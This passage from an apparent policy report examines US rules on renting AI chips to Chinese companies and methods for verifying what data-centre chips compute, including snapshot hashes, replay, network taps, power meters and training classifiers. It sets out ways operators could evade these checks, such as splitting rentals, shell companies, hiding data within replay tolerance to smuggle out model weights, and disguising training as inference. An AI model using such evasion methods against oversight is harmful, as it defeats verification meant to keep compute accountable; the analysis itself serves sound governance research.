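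A provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among its own sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together if physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate covered companies. If it doesn't have to, one data centre could provide ten of them with 700 H100s each without a licence.

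Holland & Knight note that the control can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one. If a German firm rents 1,000 H100s and provides the resulting model to a bank in Shanghai, the cloud provider may need to know about the bank. Few rental contracts give the provider the right to ask for that information, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect companies may have to amend their contracts.

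Data centres that were already serving covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. The deadline applies to providers of a "significant volume" of computing power, but the rule doesn't define that phrase. Providers that miss the deadline risk "future export restrictions", so the immediate consequence of continuing without a licence is uncertain.

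The control excludes commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. The exclusion applies only if the customer uses the computing power exclusively for that purpose, the system can't generate new content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This exclusion is harder to police than the rest of the control. KYC can establish that the customer is a video platform, but the platform could use the same chips to train a language model.

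### BIS's reading of its 2023 rule

BIS also applies its broad reading of "for an entity" to rentals. It says that its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), always covered a data centre if one covered company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total computing power.

The 50 per cent test and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold cover different arrangements. The table assumes that a foreign data centre rents H100s to a single Chinese company.

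| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |

Mint reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The provider in the third row would comply with that policy and still supply more than six times the new threshold.

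The voluntary disclosures BIS has requested could give it a much better record of past rentals, but providers have reason to hesitate because they would be confessing to something that BIS's published advice appeared to permit. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past arrangements "significant but contestable".

### The dispute over legal authority

The rule's legal basis is in doubt because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods and technology, while renting out computing power is a service. WilmerHale points out that BIS had called for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

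BIS can answer that the rule still regulates chips. Selling a chip abroad is an export whatever the buyer does with it, and US controls have long depended on a product's intended use. The 2018 law also supports BIS's claim that a chip can be transferred without moving, because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

The requirement at the time of sale therefore seems easier to defend than the one on a foreign operator that already owns its chips and takes on a new customer. A court might ask whether the end user of a rented chip is the operator or the customer. If BIS lost on that point, it could still refuse to let the operator buy more chips, but it would have much less power over chips already abroad.

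### What the threshold leaves free

If 758 H100s, just enough to cross the threshold, ran for a year at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

A covered company could rent one chip fewer and do almost as much without triggering the new control. The table shows how long 758 H100s would take to match some known training runs. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, comes from its published size and amount of training data, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The calculation includes only the parameters active for each token, about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion.

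| Training run | Total operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 19 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025, estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | About 53 years |

The threshold keeps a single rental far below the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more computation than Grok 4's, though developers seldom publish the figures. But a rental under the threshold could still provide enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading American models when it came out. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's speed at AI arithmetic. Renting 758 chips for a year provides 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice that amount.

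It also leaves room for fine-tuning existing models and for inference. A company could train its largest model on chips in China and rent 757 H200s abroad to serve users. These would serve more users than 757 H100s because the H200 has better memory, which TPP does not measure.

BIS could lower the threshold, but more ordinary customers would then need thorough checks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the present threshold. Renting 758 H100s, roughly the threshold amount, for a year costs about $16.6 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A provider is likely to know customers of that size well, and there are few enough of them to investigate individually. At a tenth of the threshold, the annual bill would be $1.7 million, and the checks would cover many more start-ups and university laboratories.

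### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer without reading the customer's data, because it has to know who to bill, how much to charge and which machines to reserve.

| What the provider sees | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers, directors and owners | A parent company in China | Nominee owners and private contracts |
| Payments | Someone other than the customer paying the bill | An intermediary paying from its own account |
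| Chip-hours | More use than the customer's business would explain | Further chips rented from other providers |
| Cluster shape: how many chips, on what network, for how long | A large group of linked chips working for weeks | A lawful developer's cluster looks the same |

The addresses customers log in from also help, but a customer can disguise theirs by connecting through a server in another country. Cluster shape is more useful for finding customers to examine more closely, although it isn't enough to tell whether they are training a model or running one. When customers rent whole servers and install all the software themselves, the provider sees less of what happens on the machines, but it can still count them and measure their network traffic.

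A reseller can keep the data centre from learning who is using the chips. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and divides them among 40 customers, the data centre may see only the reseller's name and a single payment. The data centre would need the reseller's records to find a covered company among the 40, and some of those customers might be resellers themselves.

Beneficial ownership checks are meant to identify people with large shares or formal control. The January 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as someone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If five people each hold 20 per cent on behalf of a Chinese company, none reaches 25 per cent, and the provider would have to discover their arrangement to learn who is in control. A company may also have no Chinese owners but be working under contract for a Chinese client.

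Companies can also change their nationality. Suppose the founders of a Chinese AI start-up move its headquarters to Singapore and place it under a new holding company there. The National Law Review says BIS wants sellers to ask about ownership and control by people in restricted places so that companies can't avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Those questions help if the founders stay in China, but if they also move to Singapore, the provider may have no restricted owner to find, even if most of the engineers are still in Shanghai.

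### Four rentals

**Open rental by a foreign subsidiary.** The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company rents 4,000 H100s in its own name. Even a basic check catches this case, because the provider can find the parent in a company register and the rental is more than five times the threshold. Until November 2026, the provider had no clear legal reason to refuse. It now has one, but it also has a financial reason not to check, since at $2.50 per chip-hour the customer is worth almost $88 million a year. To find providers that chose not to check, BIS would need to compare some providers' answers with their contracts and invoices.

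**Rental through a shell company.** In the Malaysian case reported by The Wall Street Journal, the Chinese company first rented through a Singapore subsidiary and later set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent. A provider that only collected documents would have seen a Malaysian customer. Asking what the customer sold, how many engineers it employed and where it got its money would have given the provider a better chance of detecting the arrangement. The visiting engineers were another clue. These signs justify further questions, but a genuine start-up can also be new, foreign-funded and short of staff.

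**Small rentals from many providers.** A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each would supply about 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold, but together they would supply nearly 111 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 7,000 chips would perform about 8.7 × 10^25 operations in a year. If slow links between sites reduced that by 37 per cent, as in the Pluralis run, the total would be 5.5 × 10^25, still more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Nobody has publicly shown a run of this size across unrelated providers, but each site would have enough memory for a very large model.

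The rule's treatment of linked data centres might cover this arrangement, because the customer's software would make the ten sites work together. But a licence is required only if a party knows about the forbidden use, and each of the ten providers may be unaware of the other nine. The rule requires companies to keep records of customer checks, but it doesn't create a central register of each customer's total rentals. If providers reported every customer with more than 100 H100s, along with its beneficial owners, BIS could add the rentals together. This would immediately reveal a customer that rented under its own name, but one that used ten shell companies would escape detection unless BIS found a link between them, such as a shared payer or director.

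Splitting the work across providers exposes the customer to more checks. If each provider had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting a false identity, ten providers would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one detection. But the chances are not independent, since documents that pass one provider's checks will probably pass another's. A provider that turns the customer away also has to report the attempt, or the customer can try another provider.

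**A provider built for one client.** Investors in Japan could set up a cloud company and order 8,000 H100s for a single client in China. At the server price in the Lui case, the order would cost about $281 million. A new company can seldom borrow that much without showing its lenders a long-term contract with a customer, and the chip seller can ask to see the same contract. This makes the case easier to detect before shipment than after, when the provider needs nothing more from the seller. The arrangement exceeds both the TPP threshold and the 50 per cent limit, so the provider has a strong reason to invent other customers. Usage logs could expose this by showing that those customers use no chips. As the Megaspeed case shows, counting the chips would help little with such a provider, because a count doesn't reveal who the clients are.

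### Data centres inside the United States

The new Remote Access Rule does not restrict covered companies from renting chips in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips installed in a US data centre have not left the country. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover these rentals. A Chinese company that needs a licensed provider to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan could therefore rent the same number from a US data centre without triggering the rule, though other controls, such as those on military uses, might still apply.

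US officials can investigate such a rental more easily than one in Johor, because they can demand the provider's records and question its staff without another government's consent. But they first need a reason to look, and the January 2024 proposal would have given them a regular source of information about foreign customers.

Two members of the House introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help a provider that wants to report a suspicious customer but fears legal trouble for sharing the customer's information. It would do little about a provider that would rather keep the customer, and nothing about rentals that the provider had no reason to suspect.

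## Checking what a declared facility has run

A cloud provider that identifies its customers honestly can still give a false or incomplete report of what the chips in a declared facility did, and so can a developer with its own data centre. The Remote Access Rule already relies on such reports for its recommender-system exclusion, and a treaty that capped training runs would rely on them for every large site.

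The report can be wrong in several ways:

- An unreported job is missing from the records altogether.
- An understated job appears in the records as smaller than it was, for example as 2,000 chips for a month when it used 5,000.
- An undisclosed customer is one whose job appears at its true size, but under another name or none.

Measuring what the chips did can expose missing or understated work, but not an undisclosed customer, because the totals are still correct. Finding undisclosed customers requires customer checks.

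### Accounting for the chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart call the basic check "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, and verifiers confirm that the entries are true. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. In its simplest form, the account has to balance like this:

chips × time × achievable speed = declared work + idle capacity

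If the right-hand side is smaller, the difference is unexplained. Even a small difference matters at a large site, because 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in six months.

| Unexplained share of capacity | Operations in six months | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.2 × 10^23 | More than Covenant-72B |
| 0.5% | 3.1 × 10^24 | Slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 |
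| 2% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above a cap of 10^25 |
| 5% | 3.1 × 10^25 | About four-fifths of Llama 3 405B |

The achievable speed is the hardest term to estimate. Suppose an operator declares a permitted run of 10^25 operations and says that its chips reached 40 per cent of peak speed. The run would then account for about 292,000 chip-days. If the chips really reached 50 per cent, the run took only 234,000 chip-days, and the operator could use the other 58,000 for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^24 operations while the account still balanced. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed for a given job and cluster among the unsolved research problems.

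An operator can also run hidden work during time it reports as idle. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests requiring proofs of work or memory, which a chip can produce only if it has done a set amount of arithmetic or is holding specified data. If these proofs accounted for more than 95 per cent of computation, a developer could hide at most 5 per cent. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way round this, unless AI sped up their research. But as the table shows, 5 per cent of a very large site is still a lot of computing power.

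### Shavit's scheme

Much of the later work builds on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The scheme checks training runs after the fact:

1. Each chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and saves a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data, and it reveals nothing useful about the parameters.
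2. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that is detailed enough to repeat the run.
3. An inspector collects the hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer has to say which run each one came from.
4. The inspector picks segments of the transcript and has them replayed on a cluster that both sides trust. Starting from one saved version of the model, the replay should arrive at the next.

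A hash that matches no transcript points to an unreported job. If a hash does match one, the transcript shows how large the run was. The replay is meant to stop a developer from inventing a transcript for a smaller run.

Shavit uses a rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations on H100s would leave about 29,000 snapshot hashes. If the run used 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for 29 days, an inspector who read the logs of 31 random chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of its hashes. If it used only 758 chips for 386 days, the inspector would have to read 394 logs for the same chance. Either number is manageable, but the check depends on the owner being unable to tamper with the firmware or erase its log.

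### Replaying a job and getting the same result

Replay is difficult because the same job can give slightly different results each time. Computers round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a large cluster, the order can depend on which chips finish first. A difference in one digit changes the hash completely, so an honest developer would fail a check that compares hashes.

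One solution is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check a provider's fine-tuning and inference. The provider divides the work into blocks and records the state at the start and end of each. The customer then reruns chosen blocks in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, and checks that the results match the provider's within a tolerance. Each block can be checked separately, so several enclaves can share the checking.

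But a dishonest operator can hide information within the tolerance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that an operator could conceal about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers without failing a replay. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every answer.

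The better solution is to make the results identical. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. They also report that DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. An operator would have to log which requests ran together, how it split the work among chips, and which random numbers it used. The verifier would then need the same type of chip or software that precisely imitates it.

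The computing power needed for a replay is another obstacle. Training Llama 3 405B took 16,384 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replay needs at least 81 H100s, or 11 eight-chip servers, just to hold the model and the data structures used to train it. The 88 chips in those servers would take nearly eight days to replay one hour of the original run, assuming the same efficiency. Checking a few short segments is feasible, but checking the whole run would take about as much computing power as the run itself.

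Partial replay also lets the operator cheat in the parts that nobody checks. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool the replay.

### Proofs of training and signed records

Cryptographers have looked for ways to avoid replay. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. A developer could use this method to prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the model.

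These methods cannot yet replace monitoring. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and cites research in which a "hollow" model passed zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little compute. Even a perfect proof that a declared job ran correctly wouldn't show that nothing else ran beside it, so the verifier would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

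Chips could also sign records of their own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing secure processors beside AI chips to issue "receipts" for the data that went in and what the chips did with it. The processors would turn these into a simple statement for the verifier, such as the size of a run. An unsolved problem is that an operator could present the results of computing done elsewhere as training data. For example, it could generate text with a forbidden model at another site, and the receipts would show the text only as an ordinary input file.

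*Beyond Training* (2026) rates signed records of inference in secure enclaves as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if required to use them. The hardware exists, but the main commercial AI services don't yet offer such records to users. Signed records of large training runs are further off. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing earlier research, the secure modes of current AI chips don't cover jobs that span many chips.

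### Inspectors, cameras and network taps

Monitors outside the chip don't depend on firmware that the operator might have altered, and some would work with chips already in use. They differ widely in how much access they need and how close they are to being ready.

| Method | What the operator has to allow | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Entry to the halls, chip counts and access to job records | Ready now |
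| Cameras | Permanent cameras over the racks and exits | Ready now |
| Network taps | A device on every outside link, and storage of all traffic for later checks | Designed but not built at full scale |
| Power meters | Sensors on the supply cables and, for some methods, recordings of permitted work | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Trusted cluster | The code, data and parameters of any job that the inspector picks | Proposed |

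Routine inspections establish how much computing hardware a facility has. Inspectors count the chips, look for new cables and check the seals on monitoring equipment. They can also collect the job records and choose on the spot which jobs to replay, so that the operator has no time to prepare. Between visits, cameras show whether anyone removes a chip or adds a link. Neither inspecting the hardware nor filming it reveals what the chips are computing, because a server looks much the same whatever it runs.

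Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and only three include replaying declared jobs. In the regime they consider sufficient, inspectors initially have continuous access to the chips. If the inspectors can't settle a doubt about some of the hardware, the operator has to switch it off, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. This makes the regime less dependent on unproven technology, but an operator would lose a lot of money each time the inspectors remained unsure.

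A network tap copies or records the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show that declared jobs generated it. As with missing chips, about 3,000 random checks would probably find a false record even if only 0.1 per cent of the records were false.

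The device must also stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. It overwrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries no signal. Both sides supply its random numbers, and optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other could have altered.

This tap makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it doesn't prevent the training. The operator could still use the model inside the data centre and pass off its answers as those of a declared model, but a replay with the declared model would give different answers. To observe the training itself, the verifier would need taps on the links between chips. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions of these taps need redesigned hardware, and that nobody yet knows how to confirm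 from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far they have tested only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that existing equipment already does similar work at full speed. A more basic weakness is that the tap misses any data that leaves by another route. The engineers who carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives would have bypassed it, so the site would also need guards or cameras at the doors.

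### Power meters

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter should limit how much hidden work is possible. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues derived an upper bound:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

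Suppose the declared work could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy per operation, and hidden work could use as little as 1.0. An operator that ran the declared work at 1.0 could then hide extra work equal to 30 per cent of the declared work, even if the inspector knew the overhead exactly. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on A100 chips put the upper bound on hidden work at 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A real operator might not reach it, but one schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 with extra restrictions on the operator, including replay of the declared work to learn how much energy it should use. If that best case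 held for 100,000 H100s, an operator could still hide up to about 9 × 10^25 operations in six months, more than twice the total used to train Llama 3 405B. Meters therefore work better as a supplement to replay than as a replacement for it.

A more detailed recording of the current can also show when a chip departs from its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. His software learned the electrical patterns of the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged anything different. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, collected 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings for a different task, classifying a workload as training or inference.

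On the test day, Kimpson hid training bursts of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is good for one chip, but a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour at the same rate. The true rate is uncertain because less than half an hour of the declared work was inference and the rest was idling.

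The weak point is the recordings of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, because the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes them. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor miss one form of disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so nothing would have warned the inspector. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training. The trial used a tiny model of 168 million parameters and didn't include an operator who adapted to the monitor.

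A power meter for a whole facility would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the regular rise and fall in power use as a cluster alternates between calculating and exchanging results. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. All the data were simulated, so the method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

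### What an inspector would learn

To be effective, these checks need the information that operators most want to protect. Replaying a training run requires the developer's code, data and parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B would fit on a one-terabyte drive, so a single leak from the trusted cluster could give away a model that cost many millions of dollars to train. Replaying inference requires customers' questions, which may include medical details or company secrets. Power and magnetic readings can also be sensitive. Kimpson and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a model's structure from a chip's magnetic field.

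The main safeguard is to give the inspector conclusions without the underlying data. The inspector would hold only hashes until choosing a job to check. The replay would then run in the trusted cluster, and only an agreed result would leave it, such as whether the job matched its description. Both sides would have to secure the building and examine the equipment, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that an AI agent could one day examine the records for the verifier and report only its main conclusion. Both sides would then have to trust the agent, and an operator might try to mislead it by planting material in the records.

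Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only very large projects, which would spare most companies and universities but not the customers of a large AI service. With the network tap, the operator must store all traffic for as long as the agreement requires, so prompts that a company might otherwise delete after a few weeks could stay on its servers for years. Inspectors would see very few of them, but there would be much more data for hackers to steal or domestic courts to demand. A shorter storage period would reduce that risk but also give inspectors less time to ask about a suspicious job.

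## Training presented as inference

The chip-hours at a declared facility can balance even if the operator lies about what its chips did. An operator with permission to serve models can train one on the same chips and report the training as inference. This lie is useful wherever a rule restricts training but allows inference, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. Suppose a company declares that 10,000 H100s run its chatbot, but uses only 6,000 to serve customers and trains a new model on the other 4,000. At 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, those 4,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 73 days.

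Inspectors can look for physical signs of training, or check that the operator's reported model outputs are real and needed as much computing power as the operator claims.

### Why training takes three times as many operations

A model produces text through forward passes, in which its layers process the input in sequence. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so inference requires about two operations per parameter per token.

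Training starts with the same forward pass and then compares the model's prediction with the correct next token. A backward pass works out how a small change to each parameter would change the error. At every layer this takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, which gives their gradients. The total per parameter per token is therefore

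2 (forward) + 2 (error at the inputs) + 2 (gradients) = 6

This estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that the backward pass also makes training use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

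After the backward pass, a routine called the optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters. It keeps extra data about each one, which is why training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Inference typically needs two, plus space for the conversations in progress. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes for training, and 140 gigabytes plus the conversation space for inference.

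These differences produce several outward signs, but lawful inference can imitate each of them.

| Sign | Typical training | Typical inference | Lawful inference that looks like training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Parameters, gradients and optimiser data | Parameters and current conversations | Many long conversations at once |
| Traffic among chips | Heavy exchange at every step | Mostly within small groups | A very large model spread over many chips |
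| Power | Close to the maximum for weeks, with regular dips | Follows demand | A large batch job, such as summarising an archive |
| Traffic to the outside | Little | Constant prompts and answers | A batch job whose results stay on site |

During training, power dips about once a second, when chips stop calculating to exchange gradients. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for days to months, whereas demand for inference varies unpredictably. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which the synchronised peaks of training left about 3 per cent of power capacity spare, compared with 21 per cent for inference.

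### Classifying work by its physical signs

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They sampled these once a second while running 162 workloads on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. The workloads included cryptocurrency mining and video rendering as well as AI. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1 per cent of the training samples and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others.

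Collecting the readings adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with WAVE, an earlier system that distinguished families of inference workload with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. WAVE used 24 detailed performance counters, and reading them made the workload take at least 13 times as long.

The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari assume secure hardware would prevent this, but Kimpson and colleagues say the necessary tamper-resistant connections and monitoring firmware don't yet exist.

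A probe on the power cable avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp used a classifier to sort five-second recordings from one H200 into training, inference and non-AI work. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update, when the chip waits for memory and its power draw briefly drops.

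Both teams also tried disguising training. Detection became less reliable, especially for disguises missing from the classifier's training data, but improved when the researchers added examples of them. Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect when it ran on several chips, which is encouraging because a large run needs thousands. Every disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by more than a quarter. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of a whole data centre's power use, the most effective disguise let a minority of runs escape detection for a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed. A state could look for better disguises, but they would probably still require extra computing power.

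False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. If 100,000 chips were all doing lawful inference, a 3 per cent error rate would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. Waiting for repeated alarms would help only if the errors were random, but a classifier may misclassify the same lawful job every time.

Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own H200 recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training labelled every sample of a model reading prompts as training. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt-reading samples, but missed one form of hidden training completely. An inspector could not have predicted either result from the classifiers' earlier scores.

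Kimpson's own monitor flags anything unlike the declared work, so it needs no examples of training. But an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the monitor reacts just as strongly to ordinary non-AI computing. Its recordings of declared work also go out of date. In one check, the monitor used a reference recorded within a few minutes and flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of text generation on other days. A commercial service that often changes its models would need frequent new recordings.

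### When most of a training run is inference

These classifiers assume that a job is either training or inference. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, combines the two:

1. The model generates several answers to each problem.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
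4. The chips that generate answers receive the new parameters, and the cycle starts again.

The first step is real inference, so a classifier would be correct to label it as inference. This step's share of the work depends on how many answers the developer generates for each one it trains on. The table assumes that all answers are the same length, and that chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed in training but only 10 per cent when generating text, because they spend much of the generation time waiting for data from memory.

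| Answers generated per answer trained on | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time | Total operations when training passes reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 57% | 84% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 77% | 93% | 4.3 × 10^25 |

Developers seldom publish how much computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, and the available figures are from 2025. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1, about 5 per cent of the number used to train V3. xAI said it trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of its initial training. Neither figure separates generation from the rest of the work.

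Other methods also make training hard to separate from inference. A developer can train one model on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens and a model with 8 billion trains on them, the writing takes 1.4 × 10^23 operations and the training 4.8 × 10^22, so about three-quarters of the computation is inference. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. The larger model may belong to another company, which would record the developer only as a paying customer.

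Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small set of examples, can be too brief to notice. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which sixteen H100s could finish in under two hours.

### What a rule should count

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on initial training but warned that agreements might later have to cover post-training and inference. The simplest rule would count only the forward and backward passes that lead to an update of the model's weights. Inspectors could look for physical signs of those passes, but the rule would ignore most of the computation in some reinforcement learning. Under this rule, the developer in the last row of the table could use more than four times the cap without breaking it.

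A cap on all computation would remove the need to distinguish training from inference, but it would also restrict popular services. Even if it did no training, a chatbot running on 10,000 H100s at 10 per cent of their peak speed would exceed 10^25 operations in about four months.

A better rule would count all the computation that went into a model, including what the developer used to generate answers or synthetic data for it. This is closer to what a cap is meant to limit. But inspectors would have to trace where the training data came from. A company may also decide to train on a customer's conversation months after serving it, so the rule would need to add the computation used to generate the data at the time the company trains on it. The computation behind data from another company's model would be harder to count, because only that company's records might show it.

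### Confirming that claimed inference is real

Instead of looking for training, inspectors can check whether the reported inference happened. The check could work like this:

1. The operator logs each prompt and answer, the model version, the random numbers used to choose words, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together. It gives the inspectors a hash of the log.
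2. The inspectors then choose requests at random. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this order so that the operator can't know which answers to get right.
3. A trusted machine reruns the chosen requests, and the inspectors compare the results.
4. The inspectors estimate how much chip time the confirmed answers needed. Whatever remains is the most that could have gone to something else.

Several methods tolerate small rounding differences between the original run and the rerun. *TOPLOC* (2025) makes compact fingerprints of a model's calculations that still match when the rerun uses another type of chip or divides the work differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much honest runs vary and tests its method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reliably detects a wrongly configured model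 from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 output tokens. If the operator also supplies some of the model's intermediate results, a single token can be enough.

Under the fixed conditions described earlier, inference can produce an exact match, which would leave less room for dispute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports one exception, in which certain software for compressed models adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the inspector may not need the operator's hardware. The program has reproduced a complete forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by commercial standards.

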